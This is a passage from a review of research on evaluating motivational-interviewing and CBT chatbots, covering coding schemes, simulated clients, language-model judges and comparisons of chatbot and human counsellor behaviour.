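Coders using the MITI don't label what the client says, so they can't show what a compliment or a fact led the client to say. The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) covers both speakers, so the research on change talk in the previous section relies on systems of this kind. Miller, Moyers and colleagues (2008), in *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)*, date it to 1997. Miller's (2000) *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) Coder's Manual* required coders to go through each tape at least three times, while a practised MITI coder usually needs one pass. Later versions differ in what they record about the client, and Houck and colleagues dropped the scores for how strongly each client statement favoured or opposed change.

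The Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions (MULTI) is a questionnaire about a whole session. Clients, therapists or observers rate how typical various techniques were of the session, and their ratings measure how far it drew on different schools of therapy, such as cognitive or psychodynamic therapy. Researchers can therefore use the MULTI to find out whether a chatbot tended to use directive techniques, but not which of its remarks drew out change talk.

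### Clients who agree too easily

Recruiting smokers or drinkers to test a chatbot is slow, and an untested chatbot could harm them. Jha and colleagues instead used 34 recorded sessions between a psychiatrist and real patients. They kept the patients' words fixed and had language models rewrite the psychiatrist's turns one at a time.

Human coders rated the models highly, classing at least 96% of their reflections as complex, against 39% of the psychiatrist's. Jha and colleagues warn that the models' advantage may be an artefact of the measurement, since "yeah" is sometimes the most helpful reply but coders don't give it a code. The method also hides the effects of the models' mistakes, because a patient whose words are fixed can't object to a clumsy question or fall silent after a lecture.

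The alternative is a simulated client, usually a second language model. Jha and colleagues avoided this partly because earlier studies had found such clients unrealistically agreeable. Even when instructed to act ambivalent, a simulated client soon goes along with whatever the counsellor suggests.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues built a less obliging simulated client, Evoke-Sim, in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026). They used a language model to create 83 client profiles from real smokers' conversations with MIBot, the chatbot that Mahmood and colleagues describe in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*. Each profile lists the smoker's background, reasons for quitting, barriers to quitting and possible next steps.

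The conversation has three stages, which the counsellor must complete in order.

1. The client voices at least one reason to quit and one barrier. If this hasn't happened after ten client turns, the client ends the conversation.
2. The client's talk shifts towards change. A program subtracts the number of sustain-talk remarks from the number of change-talk remarks among the client's last ten, and this "change score" must reach 3.
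3. The client commits to changing, after discussing a next step.

The client also leaves if the counsellor asks about next steps or commitment three times before the third stage, or if the change score falls too low in the second or third stage. More motivated smokers tolerate a more discouraging conversation, because Zhu and colleagues base the lowest permitted change score on the smoker's own ratings of confidence, importance and readiness, each from 0 to 10. They add up the three ratings, subtract 4, divide by 5, round down and limit the result to between 0 and 3. The lowest permitted change score is minus 3 minus that result. For example, ratings of 3, 8 and 5 total 16, which yields 2, so this client leaves at a change score of −5.

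Other rules control what the client reveals. At first, the language model playing the client sees only the smoker's background. It receives at most one more item per turn, and normally only if the counsellor asks for that kind of item. If the counsellor asks for three or more kinds at once, the model receives nothing new. If the counsellor persuades or confronts, the client refuses to answer or responds with sustain talk.

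Zhu and colleagues tested three counsellors. The first was instructed to be confrontational, apply pressure and avoid empathy. The second was MIBot, and the third was MI-Evoke, which uses MIBot's instructions but also chooses a strategy before each reply. Each counsellor talked to all 83 Evoke-Sim clients and to 83 ordinary simulated clients, who had the same profiles but could see every item from the start. GPT-5.2 played all the counsellors and clients.

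| Simulated client | Counsellor | Reached the goal | Average MITI global rating | Complex reflections | Reflections per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Confrontational | 89% | 2.19 | 65% | 0.26 |
| Ordinary | MIBot | 94% | 4.70 | 95% | 0.82 |
| Ordinary | MI-Evoke | 100% | 4.44 | 90% | 0.56 |
| Evoke-Sim | Confrontational | 0% | 1.05 | 68% | 0.17 |
| Evoke-Sim | MIBot | 23% | 3.81 | 96% | 0.90 |
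| Evoke-Sim | MI-Evoke | 99% | 4.37 | 86% | 0.63 |

With ordinary clients, even the confrontational counsellor won a commitment in 89% of conversations, so the commitment rate alone barely distinguishes confronting smokers from MI. The average MITI rating did distinguish them, but its component for cultivating change talk did not. The confrontational counsellor scored 3.94 out of 5 on that component, probably because these clients produced change talk regardless. With Evoke-Sim clients, the same counsellor scored 1.06.

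The share of complex reflections was no help at all. The confrontational counsellor passed the "good" threshold of 50% with both kinds of client.

MIBot and MI-Evoke had much closer results on the MITI than on reaching the goal. With Evoke-Sim clients, MIBot did better on both measures of reflection. What the clients revealed helps explain the difference. MIBot drew out 90% of the clients' barriers but only 32% of their reasons to quit, whereas MI-Evoke drew out about half of each. MIBot seems to have listened skilfully to smokers explaining why they smoke. The rating for softening sustain talk did reflect this (2.86 for MIBot and 4.19 for MI-Evoke).

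MI-Evoke had information that MIBot lacked, so these results don't show that it is four times as good a counsellor. Before each reply, the simulator sends MI-Evoke the current stage, the change score and the label it gave the client's last remark. A counsellor talking to a real smoker would have to work these out from the conversation.

The confrontational counsellor's score of zero is also partly a result of the simulator's rules, which make clients refuse when a counsellor persuades or confronts them. No rule makes clients refuse when a counsellor praises them or gives neutral information. A chatbot that only praised would still probably do badly, because clients reveal their reasons when asked. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test a counsellor that over-affirms, so it is unproven whether the simulator can detect one.

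Evoke-Sim clients still differ from real smokers. When they talked to MIBot, 47% of their remarks included facts that weren't in the profile items they could see, compared with 55% for ordinary simulated clients and 7% for the real smokers. More importantly, Zhu and colleagues wrote the theory of MI into the rules, so their clients open up to a counsellor who follows it. Success with Evoke-Sim therefore shows that a chatbot can follow the theory, but not that it would help people stop smoking. Zhu and colleagues call for studies of how well the simulated results predict real ones.

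### Language models as judges

GPT-5.2 also gave the MITI ratings in this experiment, so one model served as counsellor, client and rater. Using a model as the rater is cheap, but its ratings are useful only if they agree with those of experts.

Models can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another when labelling what clients say. Lim and colleagues compared models' labels with experts' labels in 40 recorded interviews, using kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 0.53. Ten experts who all labelled the same seven transcripts reached 0.47 with one another on client talk and 0.74 on what the therapists did. The two comparisons used different transcripts and slightly different versions of kappa, so GPT-4o's small lead means little. The choice of model matters more, since the older GPT-4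 reached 0.42, Llama-3 70B 0.30 and Gemma 7B 0.15.

Judging whether a whole conversation was good counselling is harder than labelling individual remarks. In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that model judges score counsellors higher for being fluent and for avoiding difficult subjects. They studied cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts, rather than MI. They built simulated clients who resist when the counsellor's approach confirms their negative beliefs, and tested 19 counsellor models on 30 of them. DeepSeek-v3.2 both played the clients and judged the counsellors.

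The judge gave most of its highest marks to the four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4. On a scale of cognitive therapy skill, it even marked all four higher with resistant clients than with cooperative ones. Qin and colleagues found that these models responded to resistance mostly by teaching clients about their problems and asking for information. Clients cooperated with these models in more than 70% of turns. Models trained for counselling met more argument and denial from clients and got lower marks.

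If Qin and colleagues are right, a model judge would give high marks to the explaining that critics of chatbots complain about. But clients may also have cooperated because the general-purpose models handled them well. MI counsellors hope clients won't argue, so a lack of argument doesn't by itself show that the counsellor avoided the subject.

Qin and colleagues also say that human ratings contradict the model judge's ranking, but their evidence for this is weak. Four therapists rated conversations from six of the models and preferred a system that Qin and colleagues had built, which uses GPT-5.4 to word its replies. The judge also placed that system first among the six on four of its five measures of counselling, so the therapists and the judge largely agreed on the best one. None of the six was a general-purpose model used on its own, so nobody has checked the judge's high marks for the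 general-purpose models against expert opinion.

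## Do chatbots explain and praise more than human counsellors?

Chatbots from 2023 and 2024 taught and advised more than human counsellors did, and most asked fewer questions. They also praised more, although the evidence for this is weaker and some of the praise was good counselling. There is much less evidence on current models. Trained counsellors often fail to elicit change talk themselves, so comparisons with them also need care.

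### Seventeen therapists and seven chatbots

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) reports how 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots replied to the same two scripted clients. The first client is caught between a girlfriend and his parents. The second describes depression and social anxiety, and later has suicidal thoughts. Each script has five or six messages, and the therapists typed a reply to each before seeing the next.

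The chatbots were the versions available on 1 May 2024. Three were general assistants (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet), two were companions designed for personal conversation (Replika and Pi), and two came from platforms where users create their own characters (Character.ai and Chai).

Two raters labelled every reply with techniques from the MULTI, the list that covers different schools of therapy. The table shows how often the average therapist and the average chatbot used each technique across both scripts.

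| | Therapists | Chatbots | U | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the client to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 | 9 | 0.001 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 | 12.5 | 0.003 |
| Teaching (psychoeducation) | 2.4 | 3.7 | 22.5 | 0.02 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23 | 0.02 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 | 28 | 0.045 |
| Sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 | 37.5 | 0.16 |
| Self-disclosure | 2.7 | 2.0 | 45.5 | 0.37 |
| Naming the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 | 55 | 0.78 |
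| Total words | 392.5 | 1,414.9 | 10 | 0.002 |

The U column comes from a test that compares every therapist with every chatbot, 119 pairs in all. U is the number of pairs that go against the general trend, with ties counting as half. So a chatbot asked for elaboration more often than a therapist in only about 9 of the 119 pairs. The p column is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

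The results for elaboration and suggestions are strong for such a small study, but those for teaching, reassurance and affirmation are less certain. Testing eight techniques at once gives a fair chance of finding at least one difference by luck. A strict correction for this would lower the usual threshold for p from 0.05 to about 0.006, and only the results for elaboration and suggestions fall below that.

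The counts in the table must cover all seven chatbots. Three chatbots would make only 51 pairs, too few for a U of 55, and the published effect sizes match a comparison of 17 with seven. The three chatbots and six conversation logs mentioned in the paper's abstract refer to the logs that the therapists read and discussed afterwards.

The chatbots also wrote 3.6 times as much as the therapists, which makes the counts harder to interpret. Per word, they gave less advice and less affirmation. They made one suggestion about every 190 words, against every 130 for the therapists, and one affirmation about every 615 words, against every 490. The chatbots' rates are probably too low, because a reply that lists five suggestions seems to have counted only once. But length can't explain why the chatbots asked fewer questions. Therapists asked for elaboration in roughly six replies out of ten and chatbots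 in three out of ten, although the chatbots' replies had far more room for a question.

The scripted client sent the same next message regardless of the reply. It didn't answer questions or object to bad advice, so the study can't show whether the therapists' questions would have elicited anything from a real client. A therapist might have repeated an unanswered question, which would raise the count. Asking someone to elaborate is also broader than eliciting change talk, since "How long have you been together?" asks for detail without inviting any reason to change.

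The therapists read conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without knowing which was which. They generally approved of the chatbots' validation and reflections, but mainly complained that the chatbots gave advice before finding out anything about the couple. One therapist compared Replika to a trainee who wants to help and so tells clients what to do. Another argued, as Miller and Rollnick do, that people are more likely to believe conclusions they reach themselves.

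Most of the therapists described therapy as inquiry rather than advice, yet they made an average of three suggestions each. One therapist liked Replika's idea that the client tell his family what makes his girlfriend a good match, and objected mainly to the wording, which she would have made a question. Therapists and chatbots therefore both gave advice, but differed in how much they gave and how they gave it.

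### Chatbots told to act as therapists

Scholich and colleagues point out that companies design assistant chatbots to give information and solutions, and companion chatbots to behave like friends. Neither is a therapist's job, so a fairer test would tell the model to act as a therapist.

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, did this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, instructing each to provide MI. The models either wrote single replies within real therapy transcripts or held whole conversations with simulated clients. For comparison, Chiu and colleagues used 259 human MI conversations that other researchers had already sorted into high and low quality.

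The table shows, in percentage points, how far each model's use of a technique differed from the human average. A dash means the model did not show the difference.

| Technique | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | +31.9 | +23.1 | +19.9 | +8.5 |
| Telling clients their reaction is normal | +24.9 | +13.5 | – | +4.4 |
| Teaching | +8.8 | +20.1 | +5.0 | – |
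| Questions about experiences | −14.2 | −12.9 | – | −3.2 |
| Questions about emotions | −9.5 | −9.8 | −2.8 | – |
| Reflections on emotions | +3.4 | +7.9 | +4.4 | +4.0 |

The low-quality human counsellors also offered more solutions than average, but only by 4.6 points. GPT-4 exceeded the average by about seven times as much. When clients shared painful feelings, the gap was smaller, but GPT-4 still offered solutions 18 points more often than the average human. Three of the four models also began planning about two or three turns earlier in the conversation than the average human.

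Unlike the low-quality counsellors, the models reflected often. All four reflected clients' needs and strengths more often than even the high-quality counsellors did. Chiu and colleagues measured how often the models reflected, but not how well.

Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models often resembled low-quality therapists, but their totals are more evenly split. They compared the models with humans on how often each technique appeared, when it first appeared and what it responded to. Averaged across these three measures, GPT-4 was closer to the good counsellors in 34% of comparisons and closer to the bad ones in 32%, with the rest unclear. The larger Llama model did better, at 38% against 25%, and GPT-3.5 did worse, at 29% against 38%.

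The labels are also rough, because another language model assigned them. It scored 58 out of 100 on a standard measure of labelling accuracy, where random guessing scored 14. Differences of three or four points deserve little trust, but labelling errors probably don't explain a gap of 32 points.

A third comparison used cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which involves more teaching than MI. In *Therapy as an NLP Task*, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) followed seven volunteers from an online support service that gives its peer counsellors 25 to 40 hours of CBT training. Over 18 months, the volunteers wrote and refined instructions to make a language model follow their training manual. Iftikhar and colleagues then took 27 of the service's real conversations, kept the clients' messages, and had GPT-4 write the counsellor's side using the final instructions. Three licensed psychologists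 judged both versions without being told which was which, though the model's long replies may have given it away.

The psychologists thought GPT-4 kept to the method better because it set an agenda and stayed on the subject, whereas the peer counsellors sometimes drifted into small talk. But the peer counsellors asked better open questions. When a client described panic attacks, one counsellor's questions revealed that he had just become a father and felt new cultural expectations, and the counsellor adapted the therapy to him. GPT-4 didn't ask about his circumstances, and it tended to lecture clients and give them solutions instead of helping them find their own. Iftikhar and colleagues judged the human sessions moderately effective but uneven, and the model's sessions less effective overall.

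These clients' words were fixed too. When GPT-4 failed to ask a follow-up question, the researchers left out the client's answer to it. They also chose not to publish the psychologists' numerical ratings, because the model had never really interacted with anyone. The study therefore shows what kinds of mistake the model made, but not how much more often it made them than people did.

A later paper by the same team, *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues), lists 15 ways in which such chatbots break the ethical codes of psychologists and counsellors. Four come under poor collaboration: long replies that turn a session into a lecture, solutions imposed on the client, validation of unhealthy beliefs, and suggestions that clients cause their own distress. The list draws on the same 27 generated sessions and the same volunteers' trials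 as the earlier results, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The team also didn't check the human sessions for these violations, so the list doesn't show that chatbots commit more of them than human counsellors do.

### Is the praise excessive?

In Scholich and colleagues' study, the chatbots affirmed the client in about one reply in five, which was more often than the therapists did. In Chiu and colleagues' study, three of the models were more likely than the average human to mention a client's strengths just after the client had spoken of changing. Good human counsellors do the same, and research on affirmation and change talk suggests it may help.

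The stronger evidence of a problem concerns what the chatbots praised. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 19 people aged 18 to 23 used a GPT-4 chatbot that guided them through a CBT exercise in which they identify a distorted thought, examine the evidence for it and replace it with a more balanced one. Five mental health professionals helped write the chatbot's instructions, and four others reviewed the conversations. The study complements the scripted ones because its users were real and could object or lose interest, but it had no human counsellors for comparison.

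The reviewers thought the chatbot followed the exercise well, asked good questions and was good at validation. But it told one user "That's a great example!" when the user had barely given one. It seemed to praise most when users were writing least, so it may have been offering praise where it could have asked a question. One reviewer worried that people who are told they are "great" will work to hear it again, and wonder what it means when they don't. Another said the constant optimism could make a user's bad experiences seem unimportant.

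The chatbot also missed signs of what MI calls ambivalence. It treated "maybe" as yes and moved on to encouragement or the next step. One reviewer pointed out that clients who say "maybe" are often closer to no, and another said she usually stops at that point to explore their uncertainty.

The chatbot's advice could also be unsuitable. When a user had forgotten a friend's birthday, the chatbot suggested explaining this to the friend, and the user replied that it would be rude. The reviewers accepted advice to keep practising the exercise, but not advice about what to say to other people. One asked what would happen if the chatbot told a user to talk to someone who turned out to be violent.

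Agreeing with harmful beliefs is more serious than misplaced praise. Iftikhar and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with such beliefs much more often than the peer counsellors did, but give no counts. Their clearest example is a client who believed her father wished she had never been born. The model answered that she had shared a great pain, "the feeling that your father might wish you'd not been born". All three psychologists thought the reply made things worse, and one thought the client was out of touch with reality.

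An MI coder might well disagree with them. The sentence attributes the belief to the client without saying it is true, so it could count as a reflection. CBT therapists help clients test beliefs like this one, so they would expect the counsellor to question it and could reasonably object if the model never did. But the example shows that some of what one school of therapy calls over-validation is ordinary technique in another, so counts of validation depend heavily on who does the counting.

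### When the client needs direction

The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study made the opposite complaint about the second script. Once the client mentioned suicidal thoughts, they wanted the counsellor to be blunt and directive, asking about intent, plans and means, telling the client to go to an emergency department, and staying until help was on its way. Instead, the chatbots, which had been directive until then, became tentative. Replika only encouraged the client to contact a hotline, and the therapists criticised Pi for letting the client go once the client promised to seek help.

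Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific number to call. Claude and the Character.ai chatbot did so two messages after the client revealed the suicidal thoughts. Gemini had given the US suicide hotline number earlier, and repeated it.

The therapists' rankings also changed between the two scripts. For the relationship problem, they tended to rank ChatGPT last of the three chatbots, though the difference could have been due to chance. For the crisis, they ranked it first, a statistically significant difference. Some had found its replies robotic and like a textbook, but that evidently mattered less when the client was in danger. If a chatbot gave less advice in every conversation, these therapists would be pleased with how it handled the relationship problem but alarmed by how it handled the crisis.

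In Iftikhar and colleagues' sessions, GPT-4 also failed clients who mentioned depression or self-harm by ending the session abruptly without giving a crisis number. The psychologists agreed that it should not try to treat these clients, but thought that abandoning them was harmful. The peer counsellors also responded poorly, carrying on without referring clients to a professional, and one described self-harm as a common response to stress.

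### How well do humans elicit change talk in a chat?

Those peer counsellors were volunteers with a few days' training, and many people who use a chatbot would otherwise talk to someone like them, or to nobody. The best evidence on how well human counsellors practise MI by text comes from the Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention. For *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022) gave the helpline's counsellors about seven hours of MI workshops, followed by optional coaching, and then coded their chats.

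On average, 93% of the counsellors' responses were consistent with MI, and 90% of their reflections were complex. The 90% figure is much closer to the language models' score in Jha and colleagues' study than to that of the psychiatrist, who was talking rather than typing. The two studies used different coding systems, but the similarity suggests that some of the models' apparent skill at reflecting may come from communicating in text.

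Even so, the visitors produced little change talk: about 40% of what they said for or against change (48% elsewhere in the paper), compared with a benchmark of 78%. The counsellors also asked about two questions for every reflection, while even beginners are expected to offer at least one reflection per question. The models in Chiu and colleagues' study did roughly the opposite, offering many reflections and asking few questions.

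*Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* (Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues, 2024) looked at 253 of these chats in more detail. Messages counted as evocative if they affirmed the visitor, stressed that the visitor was in control, or were questions or reflections that pointed towards change. Only 18.5% of the counsellors' messages qualified. The rest included neutral questions and reflections of the visitor's distress. MI allows these, but they don't invite reasons for change.

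This weakens the contrast in Scholich and colleagues' table. Therapists who ask twice as many questions as chatbots have twice as many chances to elicit change talk, but they may not use those chances.

Janssen and colleagues think the benchmark may be too strict for people in an emergency, who need to talk about their pain before they can consider anything else. Typing is also slow, which leaves less time for evoking, and few counsellors seem to have attended more than one or two coaching sessions. Visitors improved on every measure after their chats, including the urge to kill themselves, but they improved no more with MI than with the helpline's usual method. The researchers didn't assign visitors at random, and those who filled in the second questionnaire may have been the more satisfied ones. Still, the human counsellors in these comparisons may help people without eliciting much change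 talk.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Developers have since replaced all the language models that Scholich, Chiu, Iftikhar, Wang and their colleagues tested, so those results don't show how current chatbots behave. More recent comparisons with human therapists mostly assess overall skill at CBT, and their results conflict.

Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) describes a study in which a human therapist consistently scored higher than ChatGPT at text-based CBT. The study used only one therapist, a psychiatrist experienced in CBT, who may not be typical of the profession.

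A larger study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* in August 2026. *AI Chatbots Show Promise in Therapy, But Can They Deliver Personalised Care?* (Perryman, 2026) reports that 65 university students with mild to moderate distress each had a 30-minute session with a chatbot set up to deliver CBT. The researchers scored the sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Scale and compared the results with human therapists' scores from 18 earlier studies.

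The chatbot reached the minimum standard for competence in 30 of the 65 sessions, and its average score was slightly below the human average. It did not score significantly differently from therapists in the best of the earlier studies, but this does not show that the two are equal. The therapists had also treated different clients under different conditions. Perryman reports that the chatbot was good at empathy, validation and collaboration, but less reliable at applying specific techniques or adapting them to the person. Older chatbots had shown a similar weakness. The strength in collaboration is more surprising, because Iftikhar and colleagues had found GPT-4 poor at it.

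Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), an online news item, describes a *Nature Medicine* study of 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety. A language model with an added "cognitive layer" delivered CBT better than both licensed therapists and language models without the layer. Limbic, a British company that makes AI for mental health care, designed the trial, so an independent replication would be valuable. If the result holds, it suggests that not every system built on a general-purpose chatbot shares its faults. Whether plain instructions to use MI can achieve something similar is a separate question.

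These overall scores can hide the habits at issue, since a chatbot could score well on CBT skill while still explaining more than an MI counsellor should. Two other studies from 2026 give more detail, though neither compares the chatbot with a human. Qin and colleagues' simulations suggest that newer general-purpose models still teach a lot when clients resist. In Kuhlmeier et al. (2026), experts rated a chatbot that helps people with low mood plan rewarding activities. It was best at following the procedure and needed improvement in its follow-up questions, which fits the older pattern. But it was relatively weak at positive reinforcement, the opposite of what we would expect if chatbots praise too much. The clients were artificial and often agreed too readily, so the chatbot may have had little reason to probe.

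The count of questions, suggestions and affirmations would be fairly easy to repeat on current models, because Scholich and colleagues published both of their scripts and the chatbots' replies. They invite other researchers to try the scripts on new models.

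## Can instructions make a chatbot elicit change talk?

Good instructions can make a chatbot ask far more questions and give much less unsolicited advice. It has proved harder to make the chatbot notice a client's stated reason to change and ask for more. Researchers have tried prompts of a line or two, prompts of several pages, and programs that make the model plan each reply before writing it. None of these methods retrains the model on counselling sessions.

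### GPTCoach

*GPTCoach* (Jörke, Vainio and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that coaches people to exercise more. The chatbot uses GPT-4 to hold the opening conversation of Active Choices, a coaching programme from Stanford. With ordinary prompting, the model strayed from the programme and tended strongly to give unsolicited advice, so the researchers divided the work among three chains of prompts that run in sequence each time the user sends a message.

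1. The first chain controls the topic. The conversation moves from past experience through barriers, health concerns and motivation to goals and advice, and each topic has its own instructions. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the current topic is finished before the program moves on.
2. The second chain controls the manner. One call to GPT-4 picks one of 11 strategies, such as asking a question, reflecting, affirming or advising with permission. Another call then writes a reply using that strategy. The researchers took the strategies from the MISC and left out the ones that MI discourages.
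3. The third chain decides whether to look up data from the user's phone or watch, such as step counts, and show them in a chart.

Sixteen people each used GPTCoach for a session of about an hour. Six trained coders from an MI agency then labelled the conversations using the MITI, with three coders working independently on each. The table compares the strategies GPT-4 picked with what the coders found in the finished replies.

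| | Share of replies for which GPT-4 picked it | Share of all behaviours the coders found |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 65.7% | 32.9% |
| Giving information | 12.1% | 31.1% |
| Affirmation | 5.2% | 13.6% |
| Unsolicited advice | not on the list | 6.7% |

GPT-4 picked one strategy per reply, but the coders found an average of 2.3 behaviours in each, so the columns have different bases. The coders' figures, converted to shares of replies, mean that roughly three in four replies contained a question, seven in ten gave information, one in three affirmed the user and one in six or seven gave unsolicited advice.

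So the chain controlled GPT-4's choice of strategy better than what it wrote. In one reply, GPT-4 chose to ask about injuries but began by telling the user that staying motivated is hard and that they were not alone. Additions like this explain how information could make up nearly a third of the behaviours when GPT-4 rarely chose it as a strategy. About one behaviour in seven was an affirmation. The therapists in Apodaca and colleagues' study affirmed students about once in 28 remarks, even under a broader definition of affirmation.

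Jörke and colleagues report that 93% of GPTCoach's behaviours were either consistent with MI or neutral. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a third of those behaviours consisted of giving neutral information.

The coders' comments are more informative than the percentages. When users spoke in favour of exercising, GPTCoach tended to respond with a motivational statement or advice instead of exploring what they had said. It also used too few reflections, so users seldom heard their own thoughts said back to them. One experienced coder compared it to trainee counsellors who understand the basics of MI but have not mastered it.

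The instructions may be part of the problem. None of the 11 strategy descriptions mentions change talk, so the instructions in the second chain covered how GPT-4 should respond but not what it should look for in the client's words. The description of affirming requires only something "positive or complimentary", which is close to an instruction to praise.

Users gave GPTCoach 4.8 out of 5 for making them feel supported, and mostly disagreed that its advice was unsolicited. One said it was good to be affirmed but that this had happened "quite a few times". Another found the questions overwhelming, and several wanted more direction. But almost all the users already wanted to exercise more, so the study doesn't show how GPTCoach would handle someone with strong reasons not to change.

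### The same model without the chains

Jörke and colleagues also tested how much difference the chains made. They created 160 conversations by taking the opening of a participant's conversation and adding one of ten invented client replies, each describing a different barrier to exercise. GPTCoach wrote the next reply to each, and so did GPT-4 with the same general instructions but no chains. The most experienced coder labelled all 320 replies without knowing which system had written them.

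| Share of replies containing | GPTCoach | GPT-4 without the chains |
|---|---|---|
| A question | 98.1% | 20.0% |
| Unsolicited advice | 8.1% | 43.1% |
| Advice with permission | 0.6% | 35.0% |

Without the chains, GPT-4 gave unsolicited advice in 69 of the 160 replies and asked a question in only 32. GPTCoach gave unsolicited advice in 13. The gap in overall consistency with MI is smaller, at 54.2% of behaviours with the chains and 43.9% without, because Jörke and colleagues count advice given with permission as consistent.

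The comparison is good evidence that instructions can suppress early advice, but weaker evidence that they can make a chatbot elicit change talk. It covers only one reply near the start of each conversation, whereas most of the unsolicited advice in the full sessions came later. The researchers also removed all three chains at once, and the topic chain alone might account for many of the extra questions, since its early instructions are to find out about the user. Questions in the replies may also have nothing to do with the client's reasons for changing.

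### High scores on fixed transcripts

Jha and colleagues got a much more favourable result with ten newer models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each the same long prompt, which explains MI theory, defines change talk and sustain talk, and tells the model to draw out the client's reasons instead of supplying them. It also warns that ending every reply with a question can seem mechanical.

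The researchers first tested the models on 96 transcripts they had put together from training videos and remembered sessions. An addiction psychiatrist had written the counsellor's side as well as she could, with no time limit. The researchers then tested the three best models on the 34 real sessions described earlier.

On the 96 transcripts, eight of the ten models reached at least the MITI's "fair" level on all four summary measures, and coders found no unsolicited advice or confrontation from any model. On the real sessions, all three models scored above 4 out of 5 on the global ratings. Jha and colleagues also ranked the counsellors on each session by their MITI scores, with a penalty for long replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7.

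Apart from Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models seldom affirmed clients, emphasised their autonomy or sought their collaboration. The psychiatrist did these things more than any model on the 96 transcripts. This doesn't necessarily contradict the complaint that chatbots praise too much, because MITI coders ignore generic praise, so a model with few affirmations could still give many compliments. The long prompt may also have restrained the models, since it describes affirmation as a way of recognising something specific about the client, especially after change talk.

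The researchers kept the client's words fixed, which probably helped the models. In one real session, a patient whose father drank heavily said that he had never smoked or drunk until he graduated, because he was more into sports. The psychiatrist answered "Okay." Gemini 2.5 Pro reflected that he had deliberately gone in a different direction from his father. Grok 3 made a similar reflection and added, "I really respect that determination." The patient's next line, that he played hockey and badminton, was the same whichever reply the coders read.

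The psychiatrist receives no credit for saying "Okay", while the models receive credit for their reflections. This is the measurement artefact described earlier. The fixed transcript can't show whether Gemini's reflection would have led the patient to say more, or whether he would have tired of a counsellor who answered every remark with a long interpretation.

Freezing the conversation has another effect, which matters more for comparing studies. Before each reply, the model was given the psychiatrist's earlier replies, never its own. It was therefore always continuing a competent MI session, which in effect showed it what to do next. Any poor reply disappeared before the next turn, so a lapse into lecturing couldn't lead to more lecturing. The patient's change talk had also come in answer to the psychiatrist. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated individual turns, not whole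 conversations led by a model.

### Why live conversations score lower

Candice Oster and colleagues at Flinders University tested GPT-4o in live 45-minute conversations with actors playing patients. Jha and colleagues report that it averaged 2.5 on the MITI's technical score and 2.7 on the relational score, both below "fair". *AI Not Ready to Coach Health Future* (2025), an article in the trade magazine mivision, reports that the chatbot showed some skill, including complex reflections, affirmations and attempts at collaboration, and avoided confrontation. But it eventually spent long stretches telling patients what to do, with bulleted lists of suggestions, and tried to end conversations early.

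*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of instructions. GPT-4-turbo counselled clients played by Claude 3 Opus, in Japanese, about problems at work. In six sessions the counsellor had only a minimal instruction about its role. In six others it had a structured prompt that led from the client's present concern to the future they wanted, what they had already tried, their resources and possible next steps, and that required two reflections before every question. Claude 3 Opus was the counsellor in six more sessions with the structured prompt.

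Fifteen counselling experts rated the sessions without being told which was which. The table's scores for these sessions are averages of the separate ratings Kiuchi and colleagues published.

| Study | Counsellor | Instructions | Client | Technical | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oster and colleagues | GPT-4o | Simple | Actors, live | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Minimal | Simulated, live | 2.7 | 2.1 |
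| Kiuchi and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Structured | Simulated, live | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | Structured | Simulated, live | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Jha and colleagues | Three best models | Long and detailed | Real, fixed transcript | above 4 | above 4 |

The instructions clearly account for some of the differences. With GPT-4-turbo as the counsellor throughout, the structured prompt raised the rating for cultivating change talk from 2.54 to 3.42 and the rating for partnership from 2.09 to 3.20. The improvement in softening sustain talk was small and uncertain, but the simulated clients offered so little resistance that there was hardly any sustain talk to soften.

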